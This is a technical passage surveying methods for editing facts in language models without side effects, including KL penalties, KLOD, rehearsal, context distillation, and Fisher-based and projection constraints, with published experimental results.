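The output penalty entered model editing as a way of preparing a network for edits in advance. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, added two terms to a network's ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta)+c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+c_{\text{loc}}\,L_{\text{loc}}(\theta)$$

During training, they repeatedly made a trial edit with up to ten gradient steps. $L_{\text{edit}}$ penalised trial edits that failed, and $L_{\text{loc}}$ was the KL divergence between the outputs on ordinary inputs before and after the edit. They computed gradients through the trial edit, so the network learned weights that could later be edited with less change to its outputs on ordinary inputs.

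They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by making 1,000 separate edits that each gave one image a random label. With ordinary training, the best of six optimisers changed the test error by an average of 1.77 percentage points per edit. With $c_{\text{loc}}=0.01$, the average change fell to 0.86 points, and the network's error before any edits stayed at 6.3%. Raising $c_{\text{loc}}$ to 0.1 reduced the change to 0.65 points, but the error before editing rose to 7.2%. Training took about 2.5 times as long.

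When Sinitsin and colleagues edited the whole ordinary network, RMSProp did less damage than plain gradient descent (2.29 points against 3.8). Equal-distance steps didn't make side effects worse on this task, although the two-weight example suggested they could.

De Cao and colleagues trained a second network, KnowledgeEditor, to make the edits instead of fine-tuning the original model. It takes the edit and the gradient of the edit loss as input and outputs a change to the model's weights. They trained it to minimise the edit loss subject to the KL constraint, which they checked on a random sample of other inputs at each step.

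Choosing the margin was difficult. It should be as small as possible, but if it is too small from the start, few weight changes satisfy it and training may never converge. De Cao and colleagues solved this with margin annealing:

1. Start with a loose margin, 0.1 for fact-checking and 0.001 for question answering.
2. Train the editor and measure how many validation edits succeed.
3. When more than 90% succeed, multiply the margin by 0.8.
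4. Stop lowering it at 0.001 for fact-checking and 0.00001 for question answering.

Both schedules tighten the margin by a factor of 100 over 21 reductions. The editor therefore learns to make edits first, then gradually learns to make them without side effects.

The table compares the KL constraint with the L2 limit that they tried in the same editor. The generalization figures are for machine-generated paraphrases.

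| Task | Constraint | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | L2 | 99.10% | 97.16% | 46.66% |
| | KL | 94.65% | 86.50% | 98.73% |
| Fact-checking | L2 | 99.10% | 99.01% | 45.10% |
| | KL | 98.80% | 82.69% | 98.14% |

The KL constraint preserved nearly all other answers, though fewer edits carried over to paraphrases. De Cao and colleagues recovered much of that loss by adding paraphrases to the editor's training, which raised generalization to 91.20% in question answering and 95.25% in fact-checking, with locality still above 98.5%.

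This result only partly transfers to plain fine-tuning. KnowledgeEditor was trained on more than 100,000 examples to turn a gradient into a weight change that satisfies the constraint, and it applies no penalty when making a new edit. Fine-tuning would have to find such a change during the few steps of the edit. The advantage in question answering also shrinks to about three points against L∞-bounded fine-tuning of all layers, which kept 95.56% of the answers.

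KnowledgeEditor also failed on larger models. Mitchell and colleagues tried it on four models with 2.7 to 11 billion parameters, and its success rate was never above 4%. Their own editor, MEND, used the output penalty with a fixed weight. For each training edit, they drew one random input $x_{\text{loc}}$ and minimised

$$0.1\,L_{\text{edit}}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\theta}(\cdot\,|\,x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

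with respect to the parameters of the editing network. A random input is rarely a close neighbor of the edited fact, and some of MEND's failures are what one would expect from such a sample. In one example, Mitchell and colleagues edited a 770-million-parameter T5 model to answer that Opel makes the Astra. The model still named Ford as the maker of the Mustang and Jeep as the maker of the Wrangler, but it now named Opel for the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf.

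Learned editors still use this loss. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) kept MEND's KL term but trained the editing network to make the model answer questions that follow from the new fact. In tests on Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning every parameter on the new fact with no penalty lowered accuracy from 27.7% to 16.0% on questions whose answers should stay the same and do not appear in the new fact. PropMEND raised it to 35.4%, so it must also have changed many of the model's answers, though mostly for the better.

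### Plain fine-tuning with a KL term

Mitchell and colleagues also added the KL term to ordinary fine-tuning, which better shows what the penalty does without a learned editor. At each of up to 100 gradient steps, the baseline drew one new input from the editing dataset and added the KL divergence on that input to the loss. They weighted the edit loss at only 0.01, or 0.001 for GPT-J, because the KL term had little benefit when the edit loss had a higher weight. The baseline trained only the MLPs in the last three layers of the GPT-style models, so this is localized fine-tuning.

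For these models, each edit was meant to make the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten particular tokens. Success is averaged over the original passage and shortened versions of it. Damage is the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Model | Success, no penalty | Success, KL penalty | Perplexity rise, no penalty | Perplexity rise, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
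| distilGPT-2 (82 million) | 29% | 17% | 0.938 | 0.059 |
| GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) | 55% | 40% | 0.195 | 0.026 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 80% | 36% | 0.125 | 0.109 |

In distilGPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the penalty removed around 90% of the damage, but many more edits failed. In GPT-J, it removed only 13% of the damage and more than halved the success rate. On question answering and fact-checking, edits made without the penalty had hardly lowered accuracy on other questions, so the penalty had little damage to prevent, but it still lowered the success rate by 2 to 12 points.

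These results are discouraging, but the test was hard for the penalty. One random input per step gives a very noisy estimate of drift, and the tiny weight on the edit loss may have left some edits unfinished after 100 steps.

### KLOD: preserving probabilities on the edit's own text

Jeong and colleagues changed both the edit loss and the place where the penalty applies. KLOD uses no unrelated inputs. It compares the edited model with the original on the text of the edits themselves, and its loss has three terms:

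$$L=L_{\text{odds}}+0.6\,L_{\text{nt}}+1.2\,L_{\text{prefix}}$$

$L_{\text{odds}}$ teaches the new answer. If $p_t$ is the probability of the correct token at position $t$ of the answer, the loss at that position is

$$\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{0.85}{0.15}-\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)$$

Losses of this shape are called hinges because they slope down to a point and are flat beyond it. Each token has its own hinge, which is 4.68 when the correct token's probability is 0.05 and zero from 0.85 upwards. Below 0.85, the hinge pushes the correct token's logit up with constant strength, whereas the push from cross-entropy weakens as the probability rises and is down to a fifth of full strength at 0.8.

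$L_{\text{nt}}$ preserves the balance among all the other tokens at the same positions. KLOD removes the correct token $a$ from the vocabulary, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and does the same for the original model:

$$q_\theta(v)=\frac{p_\theta(v)}{1-p_\theta(a)}\quad(v\ne a),\qquad L_{\text{nt}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\theta_0}\,\|\,q_\theta\big)$$

averaged over the positions in the answer.

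$L_{\text{prefix}}$ covers the positions within the prompt. As the model processes "The men's marathon world record holder is", it also predicts each next word of the prompt. The edit gives no reason for these predictions to change, so KLOD penalises the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at these positions.

### Why the penalty leaves out the edit target

A KL penalty over the full vocabulary would oppose the edit at the positions of the new answer. An identity from Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, shows how much of the penalty comes from the edit itself. They derived it for training small image classifiers to imitate larger ones, but it holds for any two distributions. If $p_a$ and $p'_a$ are the probabilities of token $a$ before and after the edit, then

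$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\left[p_a\log\frac{p_a}{p'_a}+(1-p_a)\log\frac{1-p_a}{1-p'_a}\right]+(1-p_a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q')$$

where $q$ and $q'$ are the rescaled distributions without $a$. The part in square brackets depends only on the target's probability, which the edit has to change. The rest measures change among the other tokens.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, and the first is the edit target. An ideal edit raises the target to 0.85 and keeps the other two in proportion, at about 0.095 and 0.055. A careless edit also raises the target to 0.85 but lowers the others to 0.05 and 0.10, which reverses their order.

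| | Full KL | KL without the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal edit | 1.61 | 0 |
| Careless edit | 1.79 | 0.19 |

The full divergence, which includes the target, is almost as large for the ideal edit as for the careless one, so penalising it mostly pushes the model to undo the edit. Leaving the target out makes the penalty zero for the ideal edit.

Edits can still succeed under the full penalty, however. At a weight of 0.6, the penalty pulls the target's logit down with a strength of at most 0.6, while the hinge pushes it up with a strength of 1 until the threshold. With ordinary cross-entropy in place of the hinge, a target that started near zero probability would settle at about 0.63, which is still enough to make it the top answer. Leaving the target out of the penalty therefore helps more by reducing side effects than by making the edit possible.

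### Results after 3,000 edits

Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits from each dataset to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used LocFT-BF's training procedure, with 25 passes over all the edits in batches of 100, and trained one down-projection matrix in each model. The cross-entropy rows in the table are LocFT-BF itself, so the rows in each pair differ only in the loss. Reliability was at least 99.6% throughout. Locality is the share of answer tokens on unrelated prompts for which the model's top choice under teacher forcing is unchanged after editing.

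| Model and dataset | Loss | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, CounterFact | Cross-entropy | 55.83% | 1.87% | 41.92% |
| | KLOD | 47.37% | 44.75% | 60.77% |
| Llama-3, zsRE | Cross-entropy | 89.21% | 51.24% | 62.10% |
| | KLOD | 86.85% | 86.47% | 61.42% |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | Cross-entropy | 55.20% | 8.13% | 50.05% |
| | KLOD | 68.10% | 29.45% | 50.48% |
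| Qwen2.5, zsRE | Cross-entropy | 88.56% | 68.72% | 57.27% |
| | KLOD | 87.92% | 78.50% | 56.80% |

KLOD raised locality in all four tests. On Llama-3 with CounterFact, fine-tuning with cross-entropy changed nearly every prediction on unrelated prompts and cut capability from 62.11% to 41.92%. KLOD prevented almost all of that capability loss. Over three random seeds, locality averaged 46.5% with KLOD and 1.9% with cross-entropy, a difference much larger than the random variation between training runs.

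KLOD must do more than make weaker edits, despite its lower generalization on Llama-3. On Qwen2.5 with CounterFact, both generalization and locality rose. Even on Llama-3, KLOD did better than cross-entropy on both measures when its threshold was almost 1, the setting described earlier. Free generation on 500 of the CounterFact edits gave similar results. KLOD's answers matched the edit target exactly on 99.6% of edit prompts and 48.0% of paraphrases, compared with 99.8% and 53.0% for cross-entropy. Jeong and colleagues didn't measure locality in free generation.

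With a locality of 44.75%, about 55% of the predictions on CounterFact's unrelated prompts still changed. The model switched to a token from the edit target in only 12% of all predictions, and to something else in 43%. CounterFact's original scoring could miss much of that damage.

KLOD's locality also falls as edits accumulate. On Qwen2.5 with CounterFact, it was 44.9% after 500 edits, 34.1% after 1,000 and 29.5% after 3,000. Jeong and colleagues continued to 150,000 edits on Llama-3 with zsRE. KLOD's locality fell from over 85% to around 60%, while its reliability was still around 90% at the end. Locality with cross-entropy ended at roughly 30%.

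### Measured drift and the contribution of each term

Jeong and colleagues also measured how much the output distributions had changed. The table gives average KL divergences from the original Llama-3 after 3,000 CounterFact edits.

| Where | Cross-entropy | KLOD |
|---|---|---|
| Edit prompts, within the prompt | 2.70 | 0.03 |
| Edit prompts, non-target tokens of the answer | 8.97 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated prompts, within the prompt | 2.48 | 0.14 |
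| Unrelated prompts, at the answer | 10.14 | 1.13 |

The first two rows mostly confirm that the training worked, since KLOD minimises those quantities directly. The rows for unrelated prompts are more informative, because KLOD never trained on them. Preserving the model's probabilities on 3,000 edit prompts evidently protected them on other prompts too. But this protection is far from complete, since the remaining divergence of 1.13 is about twice that of the earlier example about Bell's patent, where the share of sampled answers that were wrong rose from 10% to 60%.

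To find out which parts of the loss mattered, Jeong and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time on Llama-3 with CounterFact.

| Edit loss | Penalty | Generalization | Locality | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | 55.83% | 1.87% | 41.92% |
| Cross-entropy | Full KL at the answer | 54.22% | 22.55% | 51.47% |
| Cross-entropy | Non-target KL | 54.42% | 26.77% | 54.11% |
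| Hinge | None | 61.73% | 2.02% | 44.24% |
| Hinge | Prompt KL | 52.70% | 9.15% | 60.78% |
| Hinge | Full KL at the answer | 53.72% | 32.90% | 57.72% |
| Hinge | Non-target KL | 52.05% | 41.30% | 60.70% |
| Hinge | Non-target and prompt KL | 47.37% | 44.75% | 60.77% |

Most of the gain in locality comes from adding a KL penalty at the answer. Leaving the target out of the penalty adds 4 points with cross-entropy and 8 with the hinge. The hinge alone barely improves locality, but it adds 10 to 15 points when combined with a penalty. A plausible reason is that cross-entropy keeps pushing the target probability up, which works against the penalty, whereas the hinge becomes inactive once the edit has succeeded, leaving only the penalty.

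Even the full KL at the answer helped considerably here, whereas a penalty on the training responses was unreliable in *Towards Continual Learning*. The two experiments differ in the direction of the divergence, the tasks and the weights trained, so excluding the target explains at most part of the disagreement.

On zsRE, the two penalties mattered about equally. Locality on Llama-3 was 50.9% with the hinge alone, 82.1% with the prompt penalty added, 81.3% with the non-target penalty added and 86.5% with both. Jeong and colleagues link the difference between zsRE and CounterFact to how improbable the edit targets were initially. On CounterFact, adding the non-target penalty to the hinge raised locality by 45.7 points for the quarter of edits with the least probable targets and by 33.3 points for the quarter with the most probable ones. That fits the earlier finding that surprising words spread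 most to other prompts. But zsRE, which has far fewer improbable targets, showed no clear difference between the quarters.

Like the threshold, the weight of the non-target penalty controls the trade-off between locality and generalization. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 increased CounterFact locality from 35.3% to 47.4% and lowered generalization from 48.2% to 45.1%. Varying the weight of the prompt penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 changed locality by less than one percentage point.

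### One matrix is not the whole model

KLOD trained a single matrix and froze everything else, so its results don't show that its objective would make global fine-tuning work. Training all the weights would give the model more ways to satisfy the edit and the penalties together, as the second weight did in the two-key memory. But it would also give the model more ways to change unrelated answers without affecting its probabilities on the edit prompts, and KLOD's penalties would not detect those changes. The other fact-editing experiments with an output penalty don't resolve this, since Mitchell and colleagues fine-tuned only a few layers and De Cao and colleagues used a learned editor.

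Global fine-tuning would also make the penalty require more computing resources. KLOD needs the original model's probabilities for every edit text, which raised the time per CounterFact edit on Llama-3 from 0.16 to 0.37 seconds. A program that changes only one matrix can recover the original model by keeping a copy of that matrix, but one that changes every weight has to keep a second copy of the whole model or store the original probabilities before training starts.

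## Training on unedited facts alongside the edits

Rehearsal, also called replay, trains the model on facts that should stay the same while it learns the edits. Each batch mixes texts from the edit set $E$ with texts from the set $U$ of unedited facts, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in E}L(x;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{x'\in U}L(x';\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the unedited facts count. In practice, each batch estimates the second sum from a small sample.

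Rehearsal pushes the model toward correct answers, while a KL penalty pushes it toward the original model's answers, right or wrong. In the invented test from earlier, the original model wrongly named Mount Kenya as Africa's highest mountain. Rehearsal would teach it the correct answer, Kilimanjaro, but a KL penalty would preserve the error. Rehearsal would also keep raising the probability of the correct year for Bell's patent from the original 0.90 toward 1, while the penalty would hold it near 0.90.

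Unlike the penalty, rehearsal can influence even the first training step. But it requires correct answers to questions about the unedited facts, and when it corrects an answer the original model got wrong, that change counts as damage under the strict definition of locality.

The two methods are nearly the same if the rehearsed answers come from the original model. *InstructReplay* points out that training on a token sampled from the original model gives, on average, the same gradient as the KL penalty, but with more noise.

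### Mixed batches in BERT

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tested rehearsal on the BERT-Base model they had fine-tuned on the original facts. They changed 512 facts and filled half of every batch with texts about unedited facts. They also kept the norm bound, because mixed batches alone had not prevented severe forgetting in preliminary experiments.

| Block trained | Rehearsal | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
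|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 72.85% | 21.06% |
| 0 | Yes | 73.31% | 18.51% |
| 5 | No | 71.09% | 16.19% |
| 5 | Yes | 76.04% | 8.73% |
| 11 | No | 69.86% | 14.71% |
| 11 | Yes | 70.64% | 15.30% |

Rehearsal left fewer unedited facts correct when block 0 or block 5 was trained. It helped only when block 11 was trained, and the gain of 0.6 points is about the size of the standard errors.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a tenfold bias toward the edits, which remained even though each batch held 128 texts about changed facts and 128 about unedited ones. The model saw each text about a changed fact ten times, but in that time it saw only about a tenth of the texts about unedited facts.

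This explains why rehearsal might help little, but not why it did worse than no rehearsal. The norm bound may be part of the reason, since the bound that gave the best average accuracy may have been looser with rehearsal. A looser bound would fit with the higher accuracy on changed facts, especially for block 5.

A larger share of unedited texts would reduce the bias, but it would also weaken the edits. When Zhu and colleagues drew batches at random from all the facts, so that edits appeared only in proportion to their share of the data, the model learned only about 50% of the edits, which is roughly its accuracy on any fact before editing.

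Rehearsal looked better with 32 edits. When the last block was trained with mixed batches, 46.47% of the other facts stayed correct, compared with 43.40% without rehearsal. Accuracy on the changed facts was 74.31% with rehearsal and 77.84% without it. The model therefore kept about a thousand more facts and got about one fewer edit right.

### Paraphrases and random facts

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, got much more out of rehearsal. They made 10,000 CounterFact edits at once to GPT-J, using LoRA in all layers to save computation. For each edit, the training data contained:

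- the edit itself;
- 15 "pseudo-paraphrases", which keep the edit prompt's wording but put random text generated by the unedited model in front of it, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English";
- 20 random facts from the dataset's training split, such as "Crate & Barrel was founded in Chicago", after a filter had removed any fact that appears in the test.

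The training set then has 360,000 examples. Training also computes the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt. The scores below show the effect of adding these changes one at a time. A model passes a prompt if it ranks the correct answer, whether old or new, above the other.

| Training | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Edits only, loss on whole sentence | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% |
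| Edits only, loss on answer | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% |
| With pseudo-paraphrases | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% |
| With pseudo-paraphrases and random facts | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% |

The pseudo-paraphrases raised generalization by 30 points and barely affected locality. The random facts raised locality by 34 points, about three quarters of the drop caused by the edits, without lowering generalization.

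LoRA was not responsible for the improvement. In a similar test on GPT-2 XL, Gangadhar and Stratos compared LoRA with fine-tuning all the weights. Locality was 78.3% before editing and fell by almost the same amount with both methods, to 74.3% with LoRA and 74.4% without it. Generalization was higher when all the weights were trained, at 91.2% compared with 86.5% for LoRA. This is some of the most direct evidence that fine-tuning all the weights can make thousands of edits without large losses on neighboring facts.

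These results call for caution, though, because the scoring misses any change to a third answer, neither the original nor the edited one, and the rehearsed facts have the same form as the test prompts. Also, one of the paper's two examples of random facts wrongly places Haines Borough, Alaska, in Nevada. If that is typical of the training data, some of the "unedited" facts were in effect additional edits.

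Training on short facts protected the model's knowledge of such facts, but the model still lost much of its ability to write. Its fluency score, which falls when text becomes repetitive, dropped from 622 to 352, and its similarity to reference texts dropped from 29.4 to 5.2. Adding Wikipedia text to the training, with a weight of 0.1, brought the scores back to 609 and 29.2 and lowered the combined edit score by less than two points.

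On zsRE, accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 27.0% before editing to 35.6% afterwards. Training on unedited facts had therefore preserved old answers and also taught the model new ones, or the dataset's style of answering.

### The dataset's answers or the model's own

*InstructReplay* tests more directly whose answers to replay during fine-tuning. It fine-tuned all the weights of three instruction-tuned models, each with three to four billion parameters, on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts in engineering or biomedicine. Before training, each model answered 9,600 general instructions once. Each training step then combined 32 examples about new facts with 32 of these saved answers. A KL term kept the model's probabilities on the saved answers close to their original values.

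The table gives the average decline on five general benchmarks, in percentage points, for this method and several variants.

| What the model rehearsed | Loss on rehearsed text | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 28.1 |
| The answers about new facts | KL | 20.6 |
| Text it had generated without any instruction | KL | 9.2 |
| The dataset's answers to general instructions | Cross-entropy | 7.5 |
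| Its own answers to general instructions | Cross-entropy | 3.1 |
| Its own answers to general instructions | KL | 2.4 |

With the same instructions and loss, rehearsing the dataset's answers led to more than twice as much forgetting as rehearsing the model's own. Switching from cross-entropy to KL made little further difference, as expected if the two have the same average gradient. The share of new questions the models answered correctly rose by about 15 points with or without rehearsal.

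Much of this damage was to how the models answered rather than what they knew. After ordinary fine-tuning, the median response on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20, while the score on MMLU, which only compared the probabilities of the answer options, fell by 0.4 points. These results are therefore strong evidence about capability but weak evidence about locality.

### Context distillation

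Context distillation changes how the model learns the new text itself. As in Learn the Inference, the model with the new text in its prompt serves as a teacher for a copy without it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* introduced a version called DiSC (Distillation via Split Contexts) in February 2026. It works on whole documents:

1. Make two copies of the model, a frozen teacher and a student to train.
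2. Pick five sentences in the document.
3. For each of them, show the teacher all the preceding sentences and record its probabilities for every word of the chosen sentence.
4. Show the student the chosen sentence alone and record its probabilities for the same words.
5. Change the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two.

For chosen sentences $s_i$ with positions in the set $I$, the loss is

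$$\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(s_i\,|\,s_1\ldots s_{i-1})\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(s_i)\big)$$

Suppose an article reports Sawe's run in London and later adds, "The world record now belongs to Sabastian Sawe." The teacher has the report in its context, so it gives the name a high probability. The student is trained to do the same without the report. Where the earlier sentences don't affect the prediction of a word, the teacher and student already agree, so the loss barely changes the student. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in the document, which may be why it disturbs more of the model's unedited knowledge.

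The experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct with three and seven billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One training set had 5,000 synthetic news passages that change facts about the world, and the other had 3,226 biomedical documents. These are the scores for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 after training on the news:

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics | Coding |
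|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 80.7% | 49.9% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.9% | 65.8% | 24.5% | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty | 40.1% | 69.8% | 27.6% | 75.0% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 75.9% | 43.5% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen for retention | 36.3% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 81.7% |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen for retention | 44.2% | 77.7% | 44.3% | 76.2% |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both methods used learning rates chosen to keep the drop on each of the three skills to about five points. Changing the learning rate alone gave ordinary fine-tuning similar retention, so much of the damage in the second row came from choosing the rate for maximum learning. DiSC still learned more at a similar level of forgetting. Across the four models, it scored 4 to 11 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the news questions and 1 to 9 points higher on the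 biomedical ones. The biomedical test has only 209 questions, so one point is about two questions.

Ordinary fine-tuning did the most damage to the skills that the models had gained in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The correlation between a skill's gain in post-training and its later loss was between 0.83 and 0.98 in three of the four models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

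The same experiments produced the mixed evidence mentioned earlier on whether KL divergence predicts forgetting. For each training method, *Updating Parametric Knowledge* measured how far training had moved the model's probabilities on the training data, then correlated this with the drop in two skills.

| Training data | Model | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Llama-3.1-8B | +0.22 | +0.54 |
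| News | Qwen2.5-7B | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Biomedical | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Biomedical | Qwen2.5-7B | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the news data, more divergence went with more forgetting, but on the biomedical data three of the four correlations ran the other way. Each correlation comes from only six trained models, and with six points it has to exceed about 0.8 to be clearly different from zero. None of them does, so the table is better evidence that KL divergence on the training data is an unreliable predictor of forgetting than that the relationship really reverses.

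Later variants change what the teacher sees or which text the two copies are compared on. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) showed the teacher a worked answer as well as the article, which raised accuracy on the new knowledge from 75% to 89%. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the student writes the text used for the comparison. After training on a safety prompt, the student's accuracy on medical questions was about four points higher than with ordinary context distillation.

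Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, combine context distillation with rehearsal for factual edits. The model writes its own questions about the new fact, and the training data also includes a few general queries with the original model's answers. After 50 sequential edits, a 14-billion-parameter model kept 88.9% of the improvement that comes from putting the facts in the prompt, and 99.8% of its performance on other queries. But this method trains only units added to the MLPs, so the result doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning the whole model.

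### Edits that are whole passages

Longer edit targets also need different locality tests. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (Xiong, Tan and Chen, 2025) studied edits whose target is a free-form passage instead of a name or a date. Earlier work had checked for side effects with a few MMLU questions per edit, and even the worst editing methods lowered the score by little more than one point. Xiong, Tan and Chen added three tests for each edit: a related Wikipedia passage that doesn't contain the edited fact, a random Wikipedia passage, and a short unrelated fact.

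The new tests revealed much more change. After single edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the paper's best fine-tuning method, which trains one matrix in one layer, the model's MMLU score fell by 0.35 points. On the new tests, the edited model's answers scored 80.4 for similarity in meaning to the original ones and 48.5 for overlap in wording, where 100 means identical. But the unedited model's answers to the edit questions already scored 64.0 for similarity and 15.7 for overlap when compared with the edit targets, so a similarity score of 80 is less reassuring than it sounds. The overlap score is also imperfect, because in long answers one early change of wording can lower it without any loss of knowledge.

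Xiong and colleagues did not test full-parameter fine-tuning, but they did train the same down-projection matrix in every layer at once. The model broke down, scoring 18.4 for similarity to the edit target and 3.7 on the locality tests. However, also training two attention matrices in every layer gave scores of 100 and 78.0, almost the same as training a single layer. Unstable training may therefore explain the breakdown better than the number of trained weights does.

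### Random facts or close neighbors

Rehearsing facts closely related to an edit makes sense because editing tends to change them more than random facts. In all four combinations of model and dataset that Xiong and colleagues tested, FT-M changed answers about related passages more than answers about random ones. On Llama-3, for example, similarity in meaning was 76.4 for related passages and 82.2 for random ones, where a lower score means more change. But in Qwen2.5, short unrelated facts changed even more than the related passages, so closely related facts aren't the only ones that need protection.

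Gangadhar and Stratos used random facts for large sets of edits but found that similar ones helped with single edits. For each edit to GPT-2 XL, they also trained on the 15 facts whose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) were closest to it. Locality on CounterFact was 69.0%, compared with 40.4% for the one-layer fine-tuning baseline and 78.1% before editing. They suggest that the choice of facts matters more when there is little training data. Random facts may also work for large sets because many of the 200,000 drawn will happen to be close to one of the 10,000 edits.

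Rehearsing close neighbors is risky because an edit can make some of them false. If someone changes the marathon record holder to Sawe but rehearses "The men's marathon world record is 2:00:35", they train the model to contradict the edit. Xiong and colleagues filtered their related test set to exclude passages that share the edited subject and relation, and a rehearsal set needs at least that filter. The filter would still miss the marathon example if the dataset stores the record time and the record holder as different relations.

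Neighbors of the edit are also a poor choice for protecting general abilities. In *InstructReplay*, applying the KL term to the new answers, which were the text closest to the new facts, prevented only about a quarter of the decline in these abilities. Applying it to general instructions on unrelated subjects prevented over 90%.

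## Steering updates into directions that other knowledge does not use

Output penalties and rehearsal discourage damage by adding terms to the loss. Another approach changes the direction of each update by estimating which weight changes would disturb the model's other outputs and removing those components.

### Unequal damage from equal steps

Let $L_U(\theta)$ be the average loss on the unedited facts and $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$ the weight change. For a small change,

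$$L_U(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx L_U(\theta_0)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L_U$ at the original weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. Zhu and colleagues argue that the middle term vanishes when an editor changes only a few facts, because training has already brought the loss on the others to a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The harm is then $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. Individual facts can still have non-zero gradients that cancel in the average, so a small step may help some facts and hurt others.

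Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the first direction and by 0.00005 in the second. An L2 bound limits both steps equally, although the first raises the loss 10,000 times as much. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which trained networks had high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest. If that holds for a language model, edits can move the weights in many directions while doing little harm.

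The assumption that the model is at a minimum is doubtful, though. Developers usually stop training a language model before it converges, and any set of facts that an editor wants to protect is only a small sample of what the model learned. The gradient overlaps described earlier are also evidence against the assumption. They summed to −532 for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, but would have summed to zero if the gradient on the known questions had been zero, as it would be at a minimum.

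### Fisher information and elastic weight consolidation

The Hessian of BERT-Base would have about $1.2\times10^{16}$ entries. The Fisher information matrix is just as large, but it needs only first derivatives, which makes it easier to approximate:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_0}(y\,|\,x')\ \nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_0}(y\,|\,x')^\top\big]$$

The average runs over inputs $x'$ and over outputs $y$ drawn from the model itself. With cross-entropy loss, $F$ equals the Hessian if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the answers. For small changes, the KL divergence between the original and edited models is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. Limiting this quantity therefore approximates the limit on output drift from the section on penalties, but an editor can compute $F$ once, before training.

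Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for learning tasks in sequence, keeps only the diagonal of $F$ and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_{jj}\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

Each weight gets its own resistance to change. This needs only one extra number per weight, but it does not account for changes to several weights whose effects cancel.

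The two-key memory shows how much that can matter. The edit changes the value stored at $k_1=(1,0)$ and should leave the value at $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged. If harm is half the squared change in the value at $k_2$, the Hessian is $k_2k_2^\top$, with diagonal entries 0.36 and 0.64.

| Weight change | True harm at $k_2$ | Estimate from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| (1, −0.75) | 0 | 0.36 |

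Both changes make the same edit at $k_1$. The second leaves the output at $k_2$ unchanged because the two weights' effects there cancel, but the harm estimated from the diagonal is twice as large for the second change as for the first. In this memory, elastic weight consolidation would favour the same update that plain gradient descent makes.

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues tried a Fisher constraint in place of their L∞ norm bound. Computing a separate gradient for every text was too slow, so they approximated the Fisher information in batches of 128. The constraint did no better, and they left a fuller test to later work. They give no figures, so it's hard to tell whether the idea or the approximation failed. Batching could have contributed, because gradients with opposite signs cancel if the program averages them before squaring.

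### Projecting the edit away from protected keys

Projection enforces the constraint directly. For the edit at $k_1$, a plain gradient step moves the weights along $(1,0)$. To leave the value at $k_2$ unchanged, the step must be perpendicular to $k_2$, so the editor subtracts the part that points along it:

$$(1,0)-0.6\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.64,\,-0.48)=0.64\,(1,\,-0.75)$$
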